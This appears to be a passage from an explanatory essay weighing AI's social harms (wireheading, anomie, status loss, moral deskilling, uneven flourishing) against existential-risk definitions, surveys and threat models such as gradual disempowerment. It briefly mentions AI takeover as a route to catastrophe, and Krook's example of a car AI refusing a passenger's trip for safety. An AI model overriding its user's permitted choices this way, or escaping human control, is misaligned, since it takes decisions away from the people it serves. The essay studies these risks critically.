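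The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd had given a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027.

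Todd's results are a good reason to raise the probability that AI becomes capable enough, but a weaker reason to raise the other probabilities. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviewed *What 2026 Looks Like*, a well-known set of predictions from 2021. The technical predictions mostly came true, including chatbots that turn into agents, but the political and cultural ones mostly didn't. One set of predictions can't prove much, but this result fits the general difficulty of forecasting social outcomes, such as whether neighbours will still know one another, without a graph to extend like the ones for test scores.

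The record therefore weakens the argument that the technology is too far off to worry about. It provides less evidence about whether people would use the technology in the ways these scenarios require.

### What experts expect

*Being Human in 2035* (2025), a survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, comes close to asking about these outcomes directly. It asked 301 technology experts how AI would change 12 human traits by 2035. For nine of the traits, including empathy and moral judgement, trust in shared values and norms, mental well-being, and sense of purpose, more experts expected mainly negative than mainly positive change. They were more hopeful about curiosity, problem-solving and creativity. However, the experts were not a random sample, and people worried about a subject may be more willing to answer a long questionnaire about it.

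*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports forecasts from 339 experts in universities, industry and policy, surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute. They predicted what share of American adults would say in a poll that they used AI for companionship at least once a day. In July 2025, 6% did. The median expert predicted 10% by the start of 2028, 15% by 2031 and 30% by 2041.

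For the last date, a quarter of the experts expected less than 16%, and another quarter expected more than 40%. One expert with a high forecast pointed to Facebook, which about half of American adults used daily in 2021. Another, with a low forecast, expected AI companionship to level off at about the share of people who go to therapy, which this expert estimated at 25%. The public's median forecast was 20%.

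These forecasts depend on how the poll questions are worded. The July 2025 poll asked about "companionship" but didn't define it. Polls that ask about emotional support or social interaction will also count for the panel's question, so the figure could rise without any change in behaviour. Daily use also isn't necessarily harmful. The widower who chats before bed, for example, still sees his daughter.

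Murphy and colleagues also asked the same panel about "social-cultural anomie", their term for a backlash against AI over intellectual decline, environmental damage and the replacement of human company. They asked what share of panellists would agree in 2030 that such a backlash had significantly slowed adoption. The median answers for this and three other unlikely barriers were between 20% and 25%. One forecaster remarked that television and cars had made people lazy without stopping the industry, which suggests that people can notice a harm and keep using the technology that causes it.

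For that question, experts predicted what other experts would say, so 20% is not the probability of a backlash. Such questions are easy to misread. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report after a reader pointed out an error in how it had framed one, according to comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

By mid-2026 the panel expected AI to do much more for health and wealth than for happiness. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert expects Americans born in 2100 to live to 95 on average, ten years longer than if it is slow. But forecasters expect life satisfaction to barely change, however fast AI progresses. People worldwide rated their lives at an average of 5.44 out of 10 in 2025, and most median forecasts for 2040 are about 5.5 or 5.6. Some forecasters mentioned a "crisis in human purpose", or doubted that everyone would share in the wealth.

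A flat average would count against predictions of utopia, but it wouldn't rule out serious harm. If half the world's people moved up one point and the other half moved down one, the average would stay the same while the gap between them grew by two points.

The Millennium Project, a network of futures researchers, is asking experts how artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most things people can) might affect social coherence by 2035. Di Berardo (2026) reports in *Deadline extended* that the project will collect answers until the end of December 2026.

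### What the public reports

Surveys of how many people now use AI for companionship give very different figures depending on what they count. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2026) found that 27% of American adults who use the internet have social interactions with AI models, but this includes people who used AI to amuse themselves. Shimabukuro (2026) objects that asking ChatGPT for a limerick about a cat is not companionship, and contrasts the figure with a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults in February 2026. *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026) found that about a fifth of respondents had tried an AI companion, but nearly a third of those had done so only once or twice.

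| What people reported | Country | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Having used AI for social, emotional or personal purposes, including amusement | United States (internet users) | 27% |
| Having ever used an AI companion | United Kingdom | 20% |
| Using chatbots for emotional support or advice | United States | 10% |
| Using AI for companionship daily | United States | 6% |
| Using an AI companion daily | United Kingdom | 1.5% |

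Estimates of how common AI companionship is range from 1.5% to 27%. The lower figures are the better guide, because daily use matters more for the harms in question than having tried a companion.

Opinion surveys are still weaker evidence than data on how people use AI. In the King's College London survey, 60% thought AI had harmed other people's ability to think, but only 27% thought it had harmed their own. Some respondents may have overestimated the harm to others, and some may have underestimated the harm to themselves, but a survey can't distinguish between these errors. Workers similarly worried less about their own jobs than about jobs in general. People are also bad at noticing slow changes in themselves, especially when the change is that they pay less attention, for example to others' feelings.

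Experts who know how to train a model don't necessarily know why people leave community groups such as choirs. The experts in these surveys have mostly learned about social effects from the same few studies as everyone else, so their agreement adds little to those studies. They also can't learn from their mistakes in time, because a forecast for 2040 can't be properly tested until then.

### The International AI Safety Report

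The broadest official assessment, the *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026, drew on more than 100 experts, including people nominated by over 30 countries. It discusses how small losses of personal autonomy could add up across economic, political and social systems until they pass a threshold and affect society as a whole. The report calls such possibilities "highly speculative" and adds that researchers have no methods for detecting or measuring such effects.

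That verdict covers only the society-wide effects of weakened autonomy. Bengio and colleagues make firmer claims about inequality, where they can point to existing differences in AI use. More than half the population uses AI in some countries, while the share is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

Some of the missing data would be fairly easy to collect. AI companies know how people use their products but share little of this with outside researchers. Few studies follow the same users for long, so it is hard to tell a temporary adjustment from a lasting change. Researchers also have little information on which occupations use AI outside the United States. Data on the loss of autonomy would be harder to collect. Researchers can't agree on how to measure this loss because they don't agree on what autonomy means when a person makes decisions with an AI.

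A speculative outcome can still be likely. If nobody can measure an effect, the lack of evidence is only weak evidence that it isn't happening. The report calls the resulting problem an "evidence dilemma," in which governments may choose bad policies if they act early and may act too late if they wait.

### The five outcomes, by strength of evidence

This ranking reflects how strong the evidence is for each outcome, which varies greatly. An outcome near the bottom could still be more likely than one near the top.

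1. Uneven flourishing has the strongest support. Workers' share of income is at a record low, a few countries own most of the computing power, and the same chatbot can help one student and hold back another. The evidence is better on money and access than on how well people's lives go, and AI also narrows some gaps in skill.
2. Loss of social status comes next. Studies of robots and cheap imports followed real workers and towns for years and found effects on family life and politics, though they can't fully separate lost status from lost income. Those shocks hit some people and spared their neighbours, whereas AI might affect most people at once.
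3. Wireheading has good evidence only in its mildest form. Randomised trials suggest that talking to an AI can displace human company, but the effects are small and the trials disagree. The evidence that pleasure could take over a whole life comes from rats and a few very ill patients. This is close to a tie with loss of status, because the trials at least tested AI itself.
4. Moral deskilling has a plausible mechanism that is partly under way, since people already ask chatbots to judge their quarrels and write their apologies. Doctors also seem to have become worse at spotting growths within months of getting AI help. But nobody has yet tested whether people lose moral skill.
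5. Anomie has the weakest support. Losing work can hurt people even when they keep the money, but that is evidence about individuals, and anomie is a condition of a whole society. The mass loss of work that would put the theory to the test hasn't happened, and industrial societies have formed new norms after earlier upheavals.

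## How serious they would be, and when they would count as existential

A likely harm can still be minor. If AI companions lead a man to see his friends once a fortnight instead of once a week, he has lost something, but few people would call it a catastrophe. But a harm that seems mild in any one year could be very serious if it affected everyone and never ended.

### Four measures of seriousness

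The seriousness of a harm depends on how badly it affects each person, how many people it affects, how long it lasts and whether people can undo it. Multiplying the first three gives a rough total. Suppose one harm lowers the well-being of a billion people by 2 points on a 100-point scale for 20 years, while another lowers the well-being of 10 million people by 60 points for 50 years. The first totals 40 billion points and the second 30 billion. But the people in the first group are still doing fine and those in the second are miserable, so anyone who gives extra weight to the worst off may consider the second harm more serious.

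Whether a harm can be reversed is a separate question from how long it lasts. The man who left his choir might stay away for thirty years, although he could go back any Tuesday. But if his brother dies while they are out of touch, he can never repair that relationship, even if they had been out of touch for only a year.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reproduces a similar scale from Bostrom. The scale classifies harms by scope, from one person to almost all future generations, and by severity, from barely noticeable to "crushing", which means killing people or permanently and drastically reducing their quality of life. Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic rather than existential if it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but allows eventual recovery. They discuss the loss of purpose separately as an "ikigai risk", after the Japanese word for purpose in life.

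The next table applies the four measures to a bad but believable version of each outcome. The entries are rough judgements, most of them based on weak evidence.

| Outcome | Depth for each person | Number affected | Duration | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wireheading | Slight for heavy viewers, severe for people who crave without enjoying | Possibly most people | Up to a lifetime, or longer if children grow up with it | Easy for some people, hard once few want to stop |
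| Anomie | Moderate | Whole societies | A generation or two after each upheaval | Good, unless change never slows down |
| Loss of social status | Moderate, severe for a few | Most people with skills that others admire | Decades, because old rankings persist | Good, if people accept new rankings |
| Moral deskilling | Slight for the person, sometimes severe for those he hurts | Anyone who delegates heavily | A lifetime, or longer if children never learn | Good while some people can still teach the skill |
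| Uneven flourishing | Severe for those at the bottom | Possibly a majority | Generations, because people inherit wealth | Good only while the worse off have some power |

Depth also depends on what makes a life go well:

| Outcome | Hedonism | Desire theory | Objective-list theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wireheading | Good if people enjoy it, bad if they only crave it | Bad for people who wanted more than a feeling | Bad |
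| Anomie | Bad if endless wanting makes people unhappy | Bad, because people want more than they can get | Bad if community is on the list |
| Loss of social status | Bad only as far as it hurts | Bad for people who want esteem | Bad if others' respect is on the list |
| Moral deskilling | Harmless to the person, bad for those he hurts | Bad for people who want to treat others well | Bad if good character is on the list |
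| Uneven flourishing | Bad for those who suffer | Bad for those who can't get what they want | Bad for those who lack the goods |

The three theories differ most on wireheading, so nobody can say how serious it would be without choosing between them. The choice matters least for uneven flourishing, because someone who is ill, poor and lonely is badly off under all three.

### When a comfortable world counts as a catastrophe

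Bostrom's 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* compares a future with what humanity could have achieved, not with life today. Besides extinction, he counts "permanent stagnation" as existential, and one form of it is a plateau that may be somewhat above the present level. He also counts "flawed realisation", in which humanity develops nearly all possible technology but uses it in a hopelessly bad way.

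In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". He includes permanent dystopias as well as extinction, and sorts the dystopias by who wants them. A few rulers may force one on everyone else, or people may be stuck in one that nobody wants because they can't coordinate to leave. In a "desired dystopia", most people want to live as they do, although their world falls far short of what it could have been.

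Suppose AI ends hunger and most diseases, and everyone lives to ninety in comfort. But after a few generations, nobody discovers anything, questions any custom or starts anything new, and people have lost the ability to do these things again. This could still be an existential catastrophe on Bostrom's and Ord's definitions, which depend on how much better the future could have been and whether that better future is still possible.

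Calling a social harm "non-existential" is partly a prediction that people will recover from it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a loss of human influence becomes existential only when people have no realistic way to restore it, which could happen while they stay alive and prosperous. Handing decisions to AI isn't enough, since people may still be able to replace the systems or change the rules.

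By this standard, loss of status and anomie are the least likely of the five outcomes to be existential, because people have formed new rankings and norms before. Wireheading could last because the people in it don't want to leave, and uneven flourishing could last because those who want change lack the power to bring it about.

### A society that could leave but never wants to

In a hypothetical country, everyone lives in a pleasure machine. The machines work perfectly, robots maintain them, and nobody is there by force. Once a year each person wakes for an hour, hears a fair description of life outside and decides whether to go back into the machine, and for 500 years everyone has chosen to go back.

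If humanity's potential means every future still open to it, this country has lost nothing, because its people could leave next year. But in a 2015 paper, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Ord defined an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large part of the future's expected value. On that definition, how likely people are to leave also matters, not just whether they can.

Suppose people depend on machines, and each generation has a 1% chance of deciding to stop. The chance that one of the next 300 generations stops is about 95%, so the machines cause a very long delay but probably not a permanent loss. Now suppose the chance starts at 10% and halves with every generation, as fewer people remember how to farm, raise children or settle an argument. Even if nobody forces people to keep depending on the machines, the chance that they ever stop is only about 19%.

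As with a single wirehead, how bad this outcome is also depends on the theory of well-being. A hedonist could say that this country has fulfilled its potential, while an objective-list theorist would call it a catastrophe if its people were unlikely ever to leave. The case therefore counts as existential only under some theories of well-being, and only if people are unlikely ever to leave.

These people's choice to live this way every year is only weak evidence against calling their lives a failure, because they choose after one hour awake and have never lived any other way. Mill thought that only people who knew two pleasures well could judge between them. The choice would be much better evidence if some of the inhabitants spent ten years outside, made friends there and then went back to the machines.

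### Gradual disempowerment

The wireheads stay because they like it. People could also lose their influence against their will, without any AI system seizing power. This is the argument of Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*. It has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures currently give people roughly what they want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
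2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. If AI does the work and thinking, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where these systems already reward things that are bad for people, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, because money buys political influence, and states and companies shape culture.
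6. If all of them drift far enough, people can no longer command resources or affect what happens, and may even be unable to support themselves. That would be an existential catastrophe.

The second half of step 2 is close to Drago and Laine's argument that governments and companies treat people well because they need them. Kulveit and colleagues also apply this argument to culture. Customs that ruined their followers have tended to die out, but AI could keep such customs going without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues add that this could happen even if every AI system followed its instructions, so keeping AI under control wouldn't be enough to prevent it.

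Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today, but AI systems make most of the economic decisions and a shrinking share of production is for humans. They consider this an enormous loss of human potential even if nobody's standard of living falls. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, so a family might be unable to pay its rent even if it could afford any virtual world it liked.

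The other social harms could make this easier. People absorbed in personalised entertainment may not bother to vote, and people without shared norms find it hard to agree on what to demand. Sharma and colleagues also suggest that workers will probably compete with people who use AI before they compete with AI alone. If those people let AI make their value judgements and still outperform everyone else, more and more important work will reflect values that nobody really holds.

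Some remedies could also backfire. A basic income would support people who lost their wages, but it would make them dependent on a state that no longer relied on their taxes.

### Would everyone lose influence?

The argument has problems at several steps. The essay *preconditions of gradual disempowerment* questions the first step, that institutions now serve people fairly well. If they already serve people badly, people have less to lose, but they also have fewer working institutions to help them correct a decline.

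*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes on the paper, raises a more damaging objection. If neither workers nor AI systems earn anything, all income goes to the people who own the machines, and they can have AI invest it for them. People with money would also still shape culture, because they would decide which songs to pay for even if AI wrote every one. The likely result is therefore that a small group holds enormous power, rather than that everyone loses it. The notes estimate that the disempowerment of all humans, if AI does what people intend, is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

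Ownership doesn't always bring control, though. British tax officials collect money in the king's name, but he has almost no say in how the government spends it. One English king was executed and another lost his throne before later monarchs accepted a smaller role, so the comparison also suggests that powerful people resist when they see they are losing power.

The objection seems right about the few people at the top but is much less reassuring for everyone else, because a permanent ruling class that no longer needed other people could also destroy most of humanity's potential.

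According to the notes, gradual problems also give people time to respond. Leaders could ask truthful AI advisers where events were heading, and only a few dozen people might have to agree on a solution. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to prevent such a response, since a country that slows down may fall behind one that doesn't. Ordinary people would also be losing the leverage from strikes, taxes and votes that they might have used to force their leaders to act.

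Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios describe a society sliding towards catastrophe with hardly any opposition. In Jedlička's view, they include the feedback that makes things worse but omit the feedback that would slow the decline, such as protest, new political movements and people's dislike of others restricting their choices. People also react to what they expect to happen. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Similarly, the expectation of very powerful AI might cause political upheaval before the AI exists.

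There are already signs of resistance. According to *Curing cancer won't redeem AI* (Teslo, 2026), Americans now seem more hostile to building data centres than to building nuclear power plants. This weakens the prediction of a smooth decline, but it doesn't show that people will end up with more influence, because a conflict over AI could also end with one side in permanent control.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* questions whether losing influence is bad at all. It argues that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that refusing to hand decisions to AI that would serve them better could be a grave mistake. On this view, losing influence is bad only if it makes people's lives go worse.

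### Is lost autonomy enough?

*When Autonomy Breaks* (Krook, 2025), by contrast, argues that people could suffer an existential loss even if AI acted in humanity's best interests. In its scenario, AI gives people better careers, finances and love lives than they could achieve themselves, but they suffer this loss because they no longer direct their own lives.

Krook makes four assumptions:

- People have free will and autonomy, and no reward can make up for losing them.
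- AI will become better than people at a wide range of tasks.
- People will therefore hand over more and more decisions, until deciding for themselves would be irrational.
- Institutions will then come to prefer the machines' decisions and resist human ones.

Krook imagines a self-driving car that must protect its passengers. On a rainy night, it refuses to drive someone to their best friend's birthday party. The passenger is safer at home, but the decision should have been theirs. If the manufacturer programmed the car to behave this way, the car is still under the operator's control, but the user has lost control.

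Krook's main comparison is with a conservatorship, in which a court lets a guardian run the affairs of someone it considers incapable. The singer Britney Spears lived under one for 13 years, while still touring and performing, and told a judge that she wanted her life back. Her case shows how distressing the loss of autonomy can be, even when others justify it as for the person's own good. But the arrangement ended after she objected. Humanity might also object and recover, and Krook accepts that people might regain their skills, though it could take a long time. If humanity did recover, the loss wouldn't be existential in Bostrom's or Ord's sense.

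Krook also compares people under such an AI to the "happy slaves" of American pro-slavery propaganda. But Krook quotes Frederick Douglass, who had escaped slavery and wrote that slaves sang most when they were unhappiest. If the slaves weren't happy, their case can't show whether autonomy matters more than real happiness. The cases also differ because slaveholders exploited people for their own gain, while Krook's AI serves the people it directs.

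The argument therefore depends mostly on the first assumption, and Krook gives little reason to accept it in such a strong form. Most people give up some autonomy for safety, for example when they let a surgeon put them to sleep. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that autonomy is one important good among several, and that a world in which everyone had lost it forever would have lost much of what makes life valuable, though a hedonist would reject even that.

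The third assumption is also too broad. An AI may know better than a woman which mortgage she should take, but a marriage is good partly because the two people chose each other. Handing a decision like that to an adviser can make the outcome worse, no matter how clever the adviser is.

### Harms that worsen one another

Bales (2025) argues in *A polycrisis threat model for AI* that several harms might add up to a catastrophe even if each would be manageable alone. The argument consists of three claims: AI will cause several distinct harms, these will make one another much worse, and the combined harm will cause or amount to an existential catastrophe.

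The second claim is plausible because harms can weaken a society's ability to deal with other harms. Suppose, with invented figures, that a society faces five problems that would each do 10 points of damage, and that it can normally prevent 80% of any damage. Each problem also lowers that percentage by 10 points, for example by taking up officials' time. One problem alone would leave 3 points of damage, so all five would leave 15 if they came one at a time and the society recovered in between. If all five came together, the society could prevent only 30% of the damage, and 35 points would remain.

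Bales describes four ways this could happen. Inequality and unemployment can cause unrest that weakens the state. Repeated emergencies can exhaust institutions, as Covid exhausted British hospitals. Rich people may be able to avoid the worst effects and so have less reason to act. And disinformation can leave people unable to agree on what the problem is.

The same reasoning applies to the five social harms. A woman who loses her job and her standing may turn to an AI companion, see less of her friends, and so have fewer people to tell her when she is treating her children badly. Parents who have lost the skill of settling quarrels can't teach it to their children. But harms can also counteract each other. Men who are angry about losing status might start a political movement, or they might play games all day instead, which could prevent a riot but also a needed reform.

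The argument is weakest where it moves from severe harm to existential catastrophe. Bales suggests three routes: extreme concentration of power, a world in which competing AI systems make the central decisions, and an AI takeover that a weakened society can't stop. Only the first two could happen while AI stayed under human control, and only if each operator could correct its own systems even though nobody could steer the combined result.

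Bales doesn't claim that any of this is likely, and sets aside AI's benefits and the ways harms might offset one another. For example, a serious accident might lead to better regulation. The model therefore gives a reason to study the five harms together, but not to expect a catastrophe.

### Do these harms deserve priority?

Some people would say these are worries for people with comfortable lives. The World Bank estimated in 2025 that about 800 million people live on less than $3 a day. Nearly five million children a year die before they turn five. A mother who has lost a child to malaria would probably accept a good deal of anomie in exchange for a vaccine. Extinction would be worse still because, unlike loneliness, it can't be reversed. If slowing AI down to protect people's sense of purpose also delayed cures, some patients would die who could have been saved.

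This is a good argument about how bad the harms are, but it wrongly suggests that only comfortable people care about them. Most of the Rohingya refugees who had worked in the experiment in Bangladesh were willing to do another week without pay. Poor people also want others to need and respect them.

Teslo argues that medical progress can't make up for the loss of agency and purpose, and that curing disease would not be worth a "permanent deprecation of most humans' existence". In an Anthropic survey of nearly 52,000 Americans, 64% were worried about losing jobs to AI, the most common fear in every state. Teslo thinks this fear is about agency, status and belonging as well as pay. Technology leaders answer it by promising to cure cancer, which Teslo sees as treating people as if they had only material needs.

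Teslo comes from biology and considers curing disease a noble mission, so the claim doesn't reflect indifference to the sick. But illness also takes away agency. A bus driver with advanced cancer can't work, travel or look after her grandson, and a cure would let her do all three again. Teslo's claim is strongest if the loss of agency is permanent and affects most people. Teslo leaves open whether anyone will have to choose between cures and agency, and society may be able to have both.

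In their essay series *Better Futures* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse give a different reason not to focus only on survival. They calculate the expected value of the future by multiplying the chance that humanity survives by how good the future is if it does. If the chance of survival is 80% and a surviving humanity would achieve only 10% of what it could, the expected value is 8% of the maximum. Making survival certain would raise it to 10%, while making the surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain 36 times as large.

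The result depends heavily on the 10% figure. If a surviving humanity would achieve 90% of its potential, making survival certain would add 18 percentage points and perfecting the future only 8. The calculation also compares only the sizes of the two problems, not how easy they are to solve. Researchers might know how to make a pandemic less likely but not how to make the next thousand years better.

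MacAskill and Moorhouse worry more about large moral mistakes, such as a future civilisation mistreating digital minds, than about loneliness or lost status. Of the five outcomes, moral deskilling is the most relevant to this concern, because people who can't notice a moral mistake won't correct it. Uneven flourishing also matters if it leaves moral decisions to a few people.

The case for giving these harms priority is strongest where waiting could make them permanent. A charity choosing between mosquito nets and a study of AI companions would probably do more good by buying the nets. The reason to act early is much stronger for a government that can tax the owners of AI now but may be unable to in twenty years.

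### The reversal test

People may also judge these futures harshly because they are attached to the way they live now. In a 2006 paper, Bostrom and Ord proposed a "reversal test" for this kind of bias. Under the test, someone who thinks increasing a quantity would be bad also has to say whether reducing it would be good. If they think that would be bad too, they should explain why the present amount happens to be about right. If they can't, they may simply prefer what they are used to.

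Several of these worries reflect more than a preference for the present, because people who hold them would usually welcome a change in the opposite direction. Someone who thinks it would be bad to see less of their friends usually thinks it would be good to see more of them, and most people who object to a wider gap between rich and poor would welcome a narrower one.

Work is a harder case. Many people think a ten-hour week would leave them bored and aimless and a sixty-hour week would be miserable, so they have to explain why something near forty hours is best. Perhaps forty hours leaves enough time for children while still giving the week structure, but a factory owner in 1850 might have defended seventy hours just as confidently.

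Bostrom and Ord also proposed a "double reversal test". Suppose a virus leaves everyone too tired to work more than two hours a day. Machines take over the rest of the work, and people gradually build their lives around choirs, gardens and grandchildren. Forty years later, doctors find a cure. If people don't want to return to eight-hour days, that is some evidence that today's fear of shorter hours comes from habit. However, it is only evidence about life in a society that has already adapted, and the years of adapting could still have been awful.

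Someone can have good reasons for not wanting a change in either direction. Bostrom and Ord accept that change can itself be harmful or risky, and that evolution may have suited people to present conditions. The 55-year-old trucker's grief is a real harm even if his grandchildren are happier without lorries to drive. The test works best for something people can have more or less of, such as hours of work. It is hard to apply to moving from ordinary life into a pleasure machine, because so much changes at once.

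The test also cannot show what people should value. The people in the pleasure machines might welcome a stronger current and refuse a weaker one, and they would then pass the test as easily as someone who wants more time with friends.
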